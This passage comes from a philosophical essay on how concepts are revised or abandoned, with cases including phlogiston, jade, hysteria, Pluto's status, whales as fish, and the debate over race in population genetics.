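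In a later paper, *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis says it is vague how closely something must match a concept for the concept to refer to it. He supposes, for example, that nothing settles whether Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen or to nothing.

| Belief about dephlogisticated air | True of oxygen? |
|---|---|
| Heated mercury calx gives it off | Yes |
| A candle burns brilliantly in it | Yes |
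| Mice can breathe it | Yes |
| It is air that has lost its phlogiston | No |
| Things burn well in it because it can absorb a lot of phlogiston | No |

Oxygen fits three of the five beliefs, or 60%, and nothing else fits better. If fitting half of them is enough, dephlogisticated air exists and Priestley discovered it, but if the threshold is three quarters, it doesn't exist. No further experiment on the gas would show which threshold to use.

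Weighting the beliefs differently can also change the result. If the fourth belief counts four times as much as each of the others, oxygen scores only three out of eight and fails even the lower threshold. Joyce's non-negotiable commitment is the extreme case, a belief with so much weight that if it alone is false, nothing fits the concept.

In 1972 Lewis thought that if two trios fitted the detective's story equally well, the names in it would refer to nobody. He later leaned towards saying that the names would be ambiguous. If two different things fitted people's beliefs about wellbeing equally well, his earlier view would imply that there is no wellbeing, and his later one that there are two kinds of it.

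### From reference to existence

Even if philosophers agreed on a threshold, Bishop and Stich doubt that they could work out what exists from what words refer to. Their main example is an argument against the existence of beliefs:

1. "Belief" is a term of folk psychology, which is a radically false theory.
2. The central terms of a radically false theory refer to nothing.
3. So "belief" refers to nothing.
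4. Something is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to it.
5. So there are no beliefs.

Step 2 comes from a description theory of reference. The philosopher William Lycan prefers a causal theory and expects "belief" to refer to some inner state that carries information, even if that state has few of the properties people attribute to beliefs. Together with step 4, his view implies that beliefs exist.

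Bishop and Stich object to both arguments as they did to Kitcher's. They accept step 4, since nothing could count as reference unless it made statements like it true. But the two theories give different results for "belief", so at most one can make step 4 true, and perhaps neither does. Each side needs to show that its own theory makes step 4 true, and Bishop and Stich know of nobody who has tried.

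In *What is Wrong with Arguments from Reference?*, Cohnitz (2007) replies that no premise is missing. The relevant theories of reference imply statements like step 4, so it is enough to argue that one of these theories is true. One could do this by checking the theory's results for many uncontroversial words, then trusting it about "belief". Michael Bishop objected that this check requires another way of finding out what exists, and that this other way already works in most cases. Cohnitz answers that the few remaining cases may be the philosophically interesting ones.

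Those cases are also the hardest to judge. Stich once asked people whether Democritus, who had a very different theory of atoms, was referring to the same things as modern scientists when he talked about atoms. After about a hundred responses to questions like this, he dropped the project because people agreed so little.

Stich and three colleagues later reported that Americans were more likely than Chinese participants to judge what a name refers to in the way a causal theory predicts. They argued that philosophers cannot rely on their own intuitions to choose a theory of reference. Pinder replies that researchers can stipulate a theory of reference when they refine an everyday concept for scientific use. The refined concept should be precise, fruitful and similar enough to the original. For example, psychologists could stipulate that "belief" refers only to states that come close to obeying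 the laws of folk psychology. If no states come close, there are no beliefs in that sense.

This answers the worry about intuitions, but Lycan could refine the concept differently and say that beliefs exist. The two sides would then disagree about which concept psychologists should use.

Mallon and Stich (2000), in *The Odd Couple*, find a similar disagreement in research on emotions. On Ifaluk, a Micronesian atoll, *song* is justified anger at someone's wrongdoing. When two people quarrel, the islanders assume that only one of them can be *song*, and they often argue about which. Some anthropologists conclude that emotions differ between cultures, while evolutionary psychologists hold that all cultures have anger and fear. Mallon and Stich argue that both sides could accept the same account of the mental mechanisms and local customs. The two sides differ over whether a word like "anger"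 can apply where the customs are different, a question researchers can set aside with very little loss.

### Jade

For thousands of years, carvers in China worked nephrite, a tough stone that contains calcium and magnesium. When they encountered jadeite, a similar-looking stone that contains sodium and aluminium instead, they were in the position of Putnam's visitor to Twin Earth. According to a Metapsychology review of Joseph LaPorte's book *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, Chinese speakers debated whether to extend their word for jade to the new stone, and then did so. By Putnam's reasoning, they should have refused. LaPorte thinks either choice was acceptable, because earlier usage had not settled whether the word applied to such a stone.

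Other gemstones show that a shared structure doesn't guarantee a shared name either. Topaz was originally a yellow stone, but jewellers now also sell blue topaz. But people don't call a blue sapphire a ruby, even though both are corundum.

LaPorte argues in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* that scientists often find that a sentence about a natural kind was vague in the language of earlier speakers, and then refine its terms so that it becomes true, rather than discovering that it was true all along. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* praises the book for showing that these refinements follow no consistent policy. If so, a theory of reference will not predict them.

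The freedom to decide has limits, though. Chinese speakers could hardly have decided that nephrite was not jade, since they had always used the word for that stone. Similarly, people might have to decide whether a slander harms someone who never hears about it, but not whether a broken leg is a harm.

### Hysteria

Ludwig (2013), in *Hysteria, race, and phlogiston*, argues that people who want to abolish a concept rely too much on one model, in which an elaborate theory posits something, a better-supported rival theory does not include it, and scientists conclude that it does not exist. Hysteria disappeared from psychiatry in a different way.

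In the late nineteenth century the French neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot made hysteria one of the most prominent diagnoses in Europe. His many subtypes included hysterical fever, tic and anorexia. In a sample of neurology textbooks from British libraries, the share of text about hysteria fell from 3.7% in 1877–1900 to 0.5% in 1950–2005. In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual replaced hysteria with narrower diagnoses, such as conversion disorder.

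Many of the symptoms once called "hysteria" still exist, so Ludwig denies that the word referred to nothing. He thinks psychiatrists dropped it because narrower diagnoses let them make better predictions about treatment, and because the word had a history of being used in a discriminatory way, as the name of a female disorder.

Charcot was also wrong about some facts. He thought a defect of the nervous system caused hysteria, but his patients' symptoms had many causes, including syphilis. Ludwig therefore places cases on a scale, with mistakes of fact at one end and choices about classification at the other.

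Phrenology is closer to the first end. Its founder, Franz Joseph Gall, was right that different parts of the brain do different work. But phrenologists judged character by measuring skulls, which made no sense once people learned that skull shape does not reveal character. Charcot mostly described and classified symptoms, which he could do without knowing their cause. Ludwig uses the same scale to analyse disputes about race.

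Psychiatrists split the concept of hysteria rather than eliminating it. Ramsey insists on a similar distinction in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't*. He finds it ironic that people who object to putting different things under one label use "eliminativism" for two very different views.

### From splitting to elimination

Taylor and Vickers (2016), in *Conceptual fragmentation and the rise of eliminativism*, list twenty concepts that researchers have split or might split, including species, memory, intelligence, health and life. They describe a common path:

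1. Researchers look for a definition that fits every clear case, but each proposal meets counterexamples. "Unmarried man" fails as a definition of "bachelor", for instance, if the Pope is not a bachelor.
2. Researchers start to judge definitions by their usefulness instead.
3. Several definitions prove useful for different purposes, so none replaces the others.

Someone then proposes dropping the original word, because people who use it in slightly different senses can argue for years without really disagreeing. Taylor and Vickers think this is a good idea only in some discussions. The case is stronger when a word has many theoretical roles, or when an argument depends heavily on what it means. A materials scientist who calls something hard may mean that it is difficult to scratch, dent or break. Where the difference matters, it is better to name the property, but everyone else can keep using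 the word "hard".

Economists who disagree about whether a tax is fair might likewise do better to discuss who pays and who benefits. This advice is less useful to a judge who has to apply a law against unfair contracts.

Taylor and Vickers also infer from their list that many more concepts will fragment, though they call this a crude induction. They chose most of their examples because those concepts had already fragmented. They note that "boiled egg" has not fragmented, and explain that no theory depends on it.

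### The sampling problem

Philosophers who argue from the history of science face the same difficulty, because they tend to use a few famous cases. Ludwig found writers comparing beliefs, the self, mental illness, basic emotions and race to phlogiston. Hardly anyone compares a disputed concept to the concepts of rust or muscle, which survived without trouble.

Judging survival rates from famous examples can be misleading. Suppose there were 100 concepts before a revolution, 80 with observable instances and 20 without, and that 76 of the 80 (95%) and 12 of the 20 (60%) survived. A writer who picked five famous survivors from the first group and five famous failures from the second would report survival rates of 100% and 0%.

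The table of 33 simple substances in Lavoisier's 1789 textbook is a better sample. Chemists later concluded that one of them, caloric, did not exist. They kept nearly all the others, although light turned out not to be a substance and lime to be a compound. The "muriatic radical" is harder to classify. Lavoisier thought it was an undiscovered element that combined with oxygen to make hydrochloric acid. The acid does contain such an element, chlorine, but no oxygen. Whether the muriatic radical exists therefore depends on where Lewis's threshold is set.

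Only one or two of the 33 disappeared. We can infer little about fairness from this rate, because most of the items on the list are materials that a chemist could keep in a jar.

Another problem with sorting cases by their outcomes is that an outcome can depend on politics, as well as on which words scientists happened to keep. Ludwig mentions that Soviet science eliminated much of genetics under the influence of Trofim Lysenko, without having a better theory. A list of abandoned concepts compiled in Moscow in 1950 might therefore have included the gene.

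### Features to check in advance

A fairer test would start with every entry in an old dictionary or textbook index. One group of people, who did not know what had happened to the concepts, would score their features, and another group would judge the outcomes. The first group could ask four questions:

- Does the concept have observable instances, which people could still pick out if they rejected the theory behind it?
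- Does it have a role that is independent of any one theory, so that supporters of rival theories can use it?
- Is its explanatory posit dispensable, by Joyce's translation test?
- Would it have a continuing practical use after people adopted a new theory?

The cases discussed so far might score as follows.

| Concept | Observable instances | Independent role | Dispensable posit | Continuing use | Outcome |
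|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Retained |
| Hotness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Split |
| Life | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Retained |
| Hysteria | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | Split, and the word dropped |
| Phlogiston | No | No | No | Little | Eliminated |
| Caloric | No | No | No | Little | Eliminated |
| Witch | No | Yes | No | Yes, in many places | Eliminated in medicine, but still a common belief |

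This table illustrates the four features but does not test them, because anyone who fills it in today already knows the outcomes. The first and third features may also overlap, because people can usually point to instances of a concept that does not depend on a particular explanation. Witchcraft is the most difficult case for an optimist about values, who cannot rely on continuing use alone.

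## Planet, fish and other categories kept for human purposes

In 2006 astronomers stopped counting Pluto as a planet, although Pluto had not changed and nobody doubted that it existed. English speakers used to count whales as fish. In both cases, people who agreed about the object could still disagree about its category.

Planet and fish are interest-relative categories, meaning their boundaries depend partly on the purposes of the people who use them. A simpler example is "edible mushroom". Slugs eat death caps, but foragers leave this species out because they want to know what people can eat. Given that purpose, the facts determine which mushrooms are edible, and foragers could not make a death cap edible by agreeing to call it edible.

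A boundary is arbitrary if nobody has a reason to draw it where it is rather than somewhere else. Many boundaries are partly arbitrary. Children's safety is a good reason for a low speed limit near a school, but hardly a reason to choose 30 kilometres an hour over 31.

### Three conditions for a planet

By 2005 astronomers had found many icy bodies beyond Neptune, including Eris, which has about a quarter more mass than Pluto. Earlier usage did not settle whether Eris was a planet, just as it had not settled whether jadeite was jade. The International Astronomical Union, which approves the names of celestial bodies, voted on a definition the next year. According to IAU (2006), a planet is a celestial body that

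1. orbits the Sun,
2. has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and
3. has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

| Body | Orbits the Sun | Nearly round | Has cleared its neighbourhood | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Planet |
| Pluto | Yes | Yes | No, it shares a belt with many other icy bodies | Dwarf planet |
| PSR B1257+12 b | No, it orbits the remnant of an exploded star | Too far away to tell | Probably | Not a planet |

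The first condition excludes every planet outside the Solar System, so in 2018 the union adopted a separate working definition for those. The third condition is vague. Wong (2026), in *Pluto isn't a planet for the same reason whales aren't fish*, points out that Jupiter shares its orbit with hundreds of thousands of asteroids. Wong answers that Jupiter's gravity keeps them there, so the condition should be that a body dominates its orbit, not that the orbit is empty.

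### Measuring dominance

Margot, Gladman and Yang (2024), in *Quantitative Criteria for Defining Planets*, turn this idea into a formula. They calculate the smallest mass that could clear the zone around an orbit within 10 billion years, roughly the Sun's lifetime, and divide the body's actual mass by it. For anything that orbits the Sun, the result is

Π = 807m/a^(9/8),

where m is the body's mass in Earth masses and a is its average distance from the Sun, with Earth's distance as 1. A body dominates its orbit if Π is greater than 1. Earth scores 807. Pluto has a mass of 0.0022 and a distance of 39.5, so it scores about 0.03.

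The threshold need not be exactly 1, because Mars has the lowest score of the eight planets, about 54, while the highest score among the other bodies is about 0.04, for the asteroid Ceres. Replacing 10 billion years with the age of the universe raises every score by 27% but doesn't change any classification. The formula also works for planets around other stars when adjusted for the star's mass. All 5,443 exoplanets that Margot and colleagues checked passed, and the lowest score was about 85, for PSR B1257+12 b.

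Alan Stern, who led NASA's mission to Pluto, objects to any test that depends on location. He told Pearson (2026, *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn't*) that Earth would stop being a planet if someone moved it to the outer Solar System. By this formula, Earth would still pass at Pluto's distance and fail only about ten times farther out. But the objection does apply to smaller bodies. If Mercury and Pluto swapped places, Mercury would score about 0.7 and Pluto about 5, so only Pluto would count as a planet.

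Margot and colleagues therefore offer a simpler alternative, which defines a planet as anything that orbits a star and has a mass between 10²³ kilograms and 13 times that of Jupiter. Mercury would qualify whatever its orbit, but Pluto is not massive enough. They admit that these limits are less obviously connected to physical principles.

Margot and colleagues also ran a computer program that sorts objects into groups without information about which ones people call planets. When they gave it the Π scores of 18 bodies, it put the eight planets in one group and everything else in another. When they gave it only the masses, it did equally well with two groups or with three, in which the giant planets and the small rocky planets were separate. Somebody still has to choose which measurements to enter, although Margot and colleagues regard the method as impartial. A geologist who entered facts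 about glaciers and volcanoes might find Pluto grouped with Mars. The gaps between the groups are real, but people choose which gap to use according to their interests.

### Moons as planets

Metzger, Grundy and colleagues (2021) argue in *Moons Are Planets* that the union adopted a folk concept by mistake. Galileo called the moons of Jupiter planets. He also argued that the planets are bodies like the Earth because our Moon has mountains, which would have made little sense if moons belonged to a different class. Until the 1920s, textbooks taught that moons were planets. Metzger and colleagues argue that the idea of a few orderly planets developed among the nineteenth-century public, and that astronomers gradually adopted it during decades when they published little about planets. They found no scientific argument for the change. Asteroids, by contrast, stopped being classed as planets in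 the 1950s, soon after Gerard Kuiper published reasons for thinking that they had formed differently.

They also object to settling such a question by vote. About 400 of the union's roughly 9,000 members voted, and the final proposal was only days old. They prefer a category of geologically complex bodies, because these help explain how life began.

Their history undermines the claim that the 2006 definition preserved an old scientific tradition, but it does not show which category is more useful now. Margot and colleagues reply that a body's orbit helps explain its geology. Io's volcanoes, for example, depend on its orbit around Jupiter. Metzger and colleagues accept two concepts of fruit, since a green bean is a fruit to a botanist but not to a cook. Specialists in orbits and specialists in geology could also use two concepts of planet, but that would not settle which list schools should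 teach.

The dispute has grown more political. In April 2026 NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, told a Senate committee that he wanted to "make Pluto a planet again". Stern would count any body that is round under its own gravity and too small to be a star, which would give the Solar System more than 100 planets, including the Moon. Mike Brown, who led the team that discovered Eris, replies in *Mike Brown is very sorry, but Pluto still isn't a planet* (2026) that anyone who denies that the Moon is a planet already accepts that orbits matter. This counts against Stern's definition but does not exclude Pluto, because a definition can require a planet to orbit the Sun without requiring it to clear its neighbourhood. The first proposal at the 2006 meeting did this and would have given twelve planets. *The Minimum Mass of Planets, Dwarf Planets, and Planetary-scale Satellites* (2025) suggests a compromise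 in which large moons become "satellite planets".

Pearson found no sign in June 2026 that the union wanted to reopen the question. The union had not put a resolution from Margot and Gladman to its 2024 assembly, and the next assembly is in 2027. Astronomers keep finding objects that are harder to classify. National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026) describes a world almost as large as Jupiter that orbits a brown dwarf, which orbits a star. A brown dwarf is an object between a planet and a star in mass. Astronomers were not sure whether to call the world a planet, a moon or something else.

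### Fish and the family tree

Biologists often prefer categories made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. Mammals form such a category, but fish do not.

```
Animals with backbones
|-- lampreys and hagfish .................. fish
`-- animals with jaws
    |-- sharks and rays ................... fish
    `-- animals with bony skeletons
        |-- salmon, tuna, eels ............ fish
        `-- lobe-finned animals
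            |-- coelacanths ............... fish
            `-- lungfish and their kin
                |-- lungfish .............. fish
                `-- frogs, lizards, birds,
                    people, whales ........ not fish
```

A lungfish is more closely related to a whale than to a salmon. The smallest complete branch that contains both sharks and salmon also contains whales and people. So if descent defined the word "fish", people would be fish. Nate Soares drew this conclusion in a 2021 thread that Zack Davis quotes in *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*. The everyday category leaves out one large part of that branch, the land vertebrates and their descendants.

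A New York jury had to decide in 1818 whether whales were fish. State law required dealers to submit all fish oil for inspection and fined them $25 for each barrel they didn't. The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818* recounts that Samuel Judd bought three barrels of uninspected whale oil, and the inspector James Maurice sued him. The naturalist Samuel Mitchill testified for Judd that "a whale is no more a fish than a man". His comparison also holds by descent, which he could not have had in mind, since whales and people belong to the same branch. Maurice's lawyers showed that people commonly used "fish oil" to include whale oil, and the jury found for him in 15 minutes.

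The verdict is sensible because the law was meant to protect buyers from contaminated oil. A dealer could contaminate whale oil as easily as cod oil, whatever the whale's anatomy. Legislators soon passed a new law covering only fish liver oil.

A more recent Californian case openly departs from biology. The state's endangered species law protects birds, mammals, fish, amphibians, reptiles and plants, but does not mention insects. Another section of the state code defines "fish" to include invertebrates. In 2022 a state appeal court relied on that definition to rule, over the objections of almond growers and other farmers, that the government could protect four species of bumblebee as fish.

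### Dupré's pluralism

In *Are Whales Fish?*, an MIT Press Reader extract from a longer essay, the philosopher John Dupré rejects the common assumption that biologists discovered that whales are not fish. Biologists did discover that whales are mammals, but this excludes whales from the fish only if nothing can be both. No dissection could show that, because "fish" is an ordinary word, not the name of a biological group. Dupré thinks that whales were fish while people used the word that way, and that people changed their usage for bad reasons. He accepts that whales are not fish now, because almost all educated people exclude them.

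Metzger and colleagues see the same change as the public successfully adopting a category that fits evolution. The newer boundary does support more inferences. Someone told that an animal is a fish can usually infer that it has gills and does not suckle its young, and both inferences would be less reliable if whales counted as fish. Dupré still seems right that biology did not force the change, since people could have learned the same facts while calling whales air-breathing fish.

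Dupré calls his general position promiscuous realism. It is realist because the similarities between things exist whether or not anyone notices them, and promiscuous because there are many such similarities and different purposes make different ones important. For example, botanists put onions and garlic in the same genus, but cooks need to treat them as different ingredients.

Wilson (1996) criticised promiscuous realism in a paper of that name, and Dupré (1996) replied under the same title. One natural objection is that the position makes realism too easy. The objects on a desk have something in common, but we can't infer anything about the others from learning that one is a stapler. A critic could therefore reserve "real kind" for categories that support many inferences, and expect scientists to find them.

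Even so, scientists may need more than one classification. Taylor (2019), in *Whales, fish and Alaskan bears*, combines an interest-relative view with pluralism about biological kinds. On some islands off Alaska, the bears look and behave like brown bears, but the DNA they inherit only from their mothers is closer to that of polar bears. A biologist who traces maternal descent has reason to group them with polar bears, while one who studies behaviour has reason to group them with brown bears.

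### Alexander and Davis

If the boundaries of categories depend partly on people's purposes, people may be free to draw them simply to make life better. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander defended a version of this idea in a 2014 essay, *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories*. He imagines King Solomon using one Hebrew word for both fish and whales because the same officials deal with both. Solomon would be making no factual mistake. Alexander uses the argument to defend classifying transgender people by the gender they identify with, since this can greatly benefit them and contradicts no fact. People have also given moral reasons for keeping or dropping racial categories.

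Davis replied in a series of essays, including *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019). He argues that people use categories mainly to infer what they have not observed from what they have. People's purposes can determine which features they want to predict, but some boundaries then predict those features better than others. A boundary drawn for any other reason makes people's inferences worse. For example, a crew who thought of dolphins as fish might leave a net underwater to keep its catch alive, and the dolphins would drown.

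Davis can accept Solomon's category because it predicts where an animal lives and who knows how to catch it. The two disagree about whether a benefit unrelated to prediction can justify a boundary. It seems that it sometimes can. The law treats everyone as an adult from the same birthday mainly to give people clear rights, not because their judgement improves overnight. But Davis's worry is serious when listeners don't know about the unusual boundary. A shop that labelled whale meat "fish" would mislead most of its customers, whereas California's definition of fish misleads few people because it is in the published code.

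### Value concepts as tools

Harm, wellbeing and fairness may be interest-relative too. People might use the concept of harm, for example, to pick out events they want to prevent, treat or compensate. If so, a deeper theory would not have to remove the concept. Astronomers kept the concept of a planet when Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, because they still wanted to study the same bodies. Likewise, a new physics of the human body would not stop someone with a broken leg from wanting a doctor to set it.

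This defence raises the problem of whose purposes count. Slaveholders had an interest in a concept of harm that ignored what they did to slaves. If "harm" means making someone's life go worse for that person, whipping a slave is harm whatever the slaveholder wants, just as a death cap is poisonous whatever the forager wants. But a slaveholder could adopt a different concept, such as damage to citizens, and apply it without factual error. Critics of slavery wanted to say that he was mistaken, not merely that he had chosen a different tool. If moral concepts must allow critics to say this, as Joyce believes, treating them as tools changes them.

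Davis's point about misleading categories also applies here. An employer who defines a "fair wage" as whatever the company pays has an obvious purpose, but job applicants who read the phrase in an advertisement will still expect pay that compares well with what others get for similar work.

Interest-relative concepts are also less useful to anyone who lacks those interests. Many Catholics avoid meat on Fridays in Lent but eat fish. An outsider can learn exactly which foods the rule covers and still have no reason to follow it. Similarly, a being that never needed anyone's cooperation and did not care about people could learn to identify unfair treatment as accurately as we do. It might even use the concept to predict who will protest, as Railton's account of unrest suggests, but it would have no reason of its own to treat anyone fairly.

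## Race and population genetics

People have used the concept of race both to describe human beings and to rank them. The concepts of harm and fairness also mix description with evaluation, so the history of race may be a better guide to their future than the history of heat or water. Over the past century biologists gave up most of what earlier writers believed about races, but governments, doctors and ordinary people still use racial categories.

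### The older concept

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Race*, the historical concept of race divides humanity into a small number of groups. Under this concept, the members of each group all inherit a biological nature that nobody else has. This nature is supposed to show in their skin, hair and bones, and perhaps in their intelligence and behaviour. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah calls the belief in such inherited essences racialism.

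Racialism implies sharp boundaries between races, but its supporters never agreed where these were. In 1684 the French traveller François Bernier counted four or five races and grouped the native peoples of the Americas with Europeans. The anatomist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach counted four varieties of people in 1775 and five in 1781.

Many writers also ranked the races. In 1754 David Hume wrote that he suspected all other kinds of people were naturally inferior to whites, citing as evidence that no other people had ever produced a civilised nation. The history of China refutes that claim. But the ranking was useful to those at the top. *Polygenic risk, population structure and ongoing difficulties with race in human genetics* cites research that found people used the modern concept of race from the start to justify slavery and colonial rule.

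Belief in racial essences began to lose scientific support before anyone could compare genes. Anthropologists had relied heavily on skull size, which they believed was fixed by race. In the early twentieth century, Franz Boas showed that the American-born children of immigrants tended to have larger skulls than their European-born parents, and attributed the difference to nutrition.

### Lewontin's measurement

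By the 1960s geneticists could identify different versions of a gene, called alleles, from blood samples. In *The Apportionment of Human Diversity* (1972), Lewontin used such data to calculate how much human variation lies between races. He took 17 genes, including those for the main blood groups, and sorted the populations that other researchers had sampled into seven conventional races.

To measure diversity, he used the formula

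H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the frequency of the i-th allele. H is 0 if everyone has the same allele and 1 if two alleles are equally common. Mixing two populations with different frequencies gives a higher H than the average of the two, and the increase measures how much they differ. For the gene for haptoglobin, a blood protein, the calculation went as follows:

1. The average H within single populations was 0.888.
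2. Pooling the populations of each race raised the average to 0.938.
3. Pooling the whole species raised it to 0.994.

About 89% of the diversity in this gene (0.888 out of 0.994) is therefore within populations. Another 5% is between populations of the same race, and 6% is between races. Averaged over all the genes, the shares were 85.4%, 8.3% and 6.3%. The Duffy blood group had the smallest share within populations, 63.6%. One of its alleles had a frequency of 7% in the African samples and 100% in the Oceanian ones.

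Lewontin gave small, isolated peoples as much weight as large nations, which exaggerates the differences between groups. He also admitted that the share of variation between races depends on how one draws the races, and would be largest if every population counted as its own race. In *Lewontin 1972 The Apportionment of Human Diversity Apportionment Check and Recalculation*, Winther (2021) found mistakes for every gene, but the corrected shares are close to the originals, at about 86% within populations, 7% between populations of the same race and 7% between races. In *Celebrating 50 years since Lewontin's apportionment of human diversity*, Edge, Ramachandran and Rosenberg (2022) say that the finding that most variation is within populations has become indispensable to any description of human genetic variation.

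Lewontin's more contentious conclusion was that racial classification does social harm and has virtually no genetic significance, so nothing justifies continuing it. *Diversity and its causes* contrasts the more than 17 pages he spent on his statistical question with the ten lines he spent interpreting the answer.

### Edwards's reply

The statistician and geneticist A. W. F. Edwards accepted Lewontin's figures but not his conclusion about classification. In *Human genetic diversity* (2003), Edwards objected that Lewontin examined each gene separately, whereas most of the information that distinguishes populations is in how the genes vary together.

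His example has two groups of equal size. At one locus, or place in the genome, an allele has a frequency of 0.3 in the first group and 0.7 in the second. For simplicity, each individual has only one copy of each gene. An individual scores 1 with the allele and 0 without it. The variance of these scores is p(1 − p), where p is the allele's frequency. The variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 within either group. In the two groups combined, the frequency is 0.5, so the variance is 0.25. The share of the variance within groups is therefore 0.21/0.25, or 84%, which is close to Lewontin's figure.

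A guess at an individual's group from this one locus will be right 70% of the time. If there are 20 such loci, which vary independently within each group, people in the first group have on average 6 of the 20 alleles and people in the second have 14. The best rule assigns anyone with fewer than 10 to the first group, anyone with more than 10 to the second, and those with exactly 10 by coin toss. With the cut-off set at half the number of loci, this rule is right for 84% of people with five loci, 90% with ten and about 97% with twenty. With 100 loci there are almost no mistakes, yet 84% of the variation at every locus is within groups.

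The example exaggerates the typical difference between races. If the frequencies were 0.375 and 0.625, about 6% of the variation would be between the groups, as Lewontin found for races. Classifying with 97% accuracy would then take about 50 loci, which is still few, since geneticists can now examine millions.

Edwards is right that people can be classified accurately even when only a small share of variation is between groups. But accurate classification does not show that the groups have essences, since no single locus in his example distinguishes them. It also does not show that the differences matter for anything else, because all 20 loci might have no effect on the body. With enough loci, the same method could separate people from two neighbouring valleys, whom nobody regards as different races.

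### Clusters and gradients

Edwards assumed two groups in his example. In 2002, Noah Rosenberg and colleagues used a computer program to look for groups in real data. They examined 377 microsatellites, short stretches of repeated DNA, in 1,056 people from 52 populations. The program sorted people by genetic similarity without using information about where they came from, but the researchers had to choose the number of clusters.

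| Clusters requested | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | One centred on Africa, the other on the Americas |
| 5 | Africa; Europe, the Middle East and Central and South Asia; East Asia; Oceania; the Americas |
| 6 | The same five, plus a cluster consisting largely of the Kalash, a small people in northwest Pakistan |

"Genetic Structure of Human Populations" (2002) found that differences within populations accounted for 93 to 95% of human genetic variation, a larger share than Lewontin had found. Only 7.4% of the alleles that appeared more than once in the sample were confined to one region, and these were usually rare even there. This is strong evidence against racial essences, because if races had essences, all members of a race should share something that outsiders lack.

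Critics suspected that the clusters came from uneven sampling. If allele frequencies change gradually with distance but researchers sample only Nigeria, France and China, the samples will look like three separate groups. In *Clines, Clusters, and the Effect of Study Design on the Inference of Human Population Structure*, Rosenberg, Mahajan and colleagues (2005) tested this with 993 markers. They found that genetic differences mostly grow with distance but also jump slightly across oceans, the Himalayas and the Sahara. They concluded that sampling alone did not explain the clusters, and added that their evidence did not support any particular concept of biological race.

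The data therefore contain real groupings, but at many scales. The same program also picked out Basques and Sardinians within Europe, so anyone who divides people into exactly five races has to give a reason for stopping at five.

### Four views of what race is

In Glasgow, in *A Third Way in the Race Debate*, eliminativism is the view that people should stop using racial terms in public life and abandon practices that rely on them. Appiah and Naomi Zack defended it with an argument that avoids having to choose between the two kinds of theory of reference:

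1. If "race" refers to whatever fits the beliefs people associate with it, it refers to groups with inherited essences, and there are none.
2. If it refers to whatever real groups lie behind its use, the best candidates are populations that rarely have children with outsiders.
3. The Amish may be such a population, but black, white and Asian Americans are not.
4. So on either theory, the groups that people call races are not races.

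Appiah later softened this view. He still thinks the everyday theory of race is false, but accepts that racial labels create real social identities, which affect how people treat others and see themselves.

Sally Haslanger defines race by those social effects. For her, a group is a race if people take its members' bodies as evidence of ancestry in a certain region, treat this as marking them for a higher or lower social position, and thereby help to keep them in it. On this definition, races are as real as social classes but would disappear in a society without racial hierarchy. Chike Jeffers agrees that unequal power created races but argues that they could continue without it, because black people might value a shared culture even after racism ended.

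Michael Hardimon and Quayshawn Spencer defend more limited biological concepts of race. Hardimon's minimalist races are groups that differ in visible physical features in ways that correspond to geographical ancestry. His concept involves no ranking and no claims about intelligence or character. Spencer argues that something is biologically real if successful biology uses it, and he thinks population geneticists use the five continental clusters in this way. He also argues that these clusters correspond to the racial categories of the US government's Office of Management and Budget, which many Americans use to describe themselves.

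The second premise is doubtful. *The risk of biological race* calls the match imperfect and questions the grouping of Central and South Asians with Europeans. The US government counts people of Indian descent as Asian. In 2024 it added a Middle Eastern or North African category, although the five-cluster analysis put people from the Middle East with Europeans. In *Is Race Minimally Biologically Real*, Kalewold (2025) challenges both the first premise and Hardimon's view. He argues that genuine biological kinds must help explain things, and that minimalist races are gerrymandered because no explanatory role constrains their boundaries.

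Joshua Glasgow's third way, which he came to call reconstructionism, is to keep racial words but change their meaning so that they refer only to social groups. This would let people keep discussing discrimination without implying anything false about biology. He thinks it would be a real change, because in the ordinary sense a race is a large group whose members disproportionately share certain visible traits. People can imagine all racial customs and inequalities vanishing while those traits remain, so he concludes that the ordinary concept is not about society. He also thinks people would sooner give up the belief that race has a biological basis than the belief that visible traits distinguish races, so in Joyce's terms only the second belief is non-negotiable.

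### Mallon on words and facts

In *'Race'*, Mallon (2006) argues that philosophers who debate whether races exist disagree much less than they seem to. Nearly all of them accept that there are no racial essences, that people classify one another by appearance and ancestry, and that this has had deeply oppressive effects. They also accept that geography once kept populations partly apart, and that racial customs still affect who has children with whom. They reach different conclusions because they use the word "race" for different parts of what they agree on.

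Mallon shows that people who disagree about whether races are real can still agree about whom a government should compensate. Someone who thinks races are real can say that the government owes compensation to black people. Someone who thinks they are unreal can say that it owes compensation to the same individuals, but describe them as people whom others classified as black.

He doubts that a better theory of reference would end the dispute, and thinks it might not matter if it did. People should avoid a word that does enough harm, even if it refers to something real, and a word may be worth keeping even if it refers to nothing. He would decide whether to use racial terms by asking, for example, whether they encourage racism, help to remedy past injustice or support identities that people value.

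Hochman (2017), in *In Defense of the Metaphysics of Race*, replies that most philosophers who ask what race is already discuss such political questions, and that the debate is worth having even if it is verbal. Korman (2024) argues that the debate is not merely verbal once we separate several questions about racial groups that philosophers tend to conflate. Mallon's account seems to fit the disagreement between Appiah and Haslanger well, since each could accept most of what the other says about society. It fits Kalewold's dispute with Spencer less well, because whether continental groups explain anything in biology is partly a question of fact.

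### Changes in practice

In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine advised geneticists not to use race as a proxy for genetic variation. It recommended choosing descriptions that suit the study instead, such as genetic similarity or place of birth. The committee accepted that using race can be appropriate in some research on health inequalities, where racism may be a cause.

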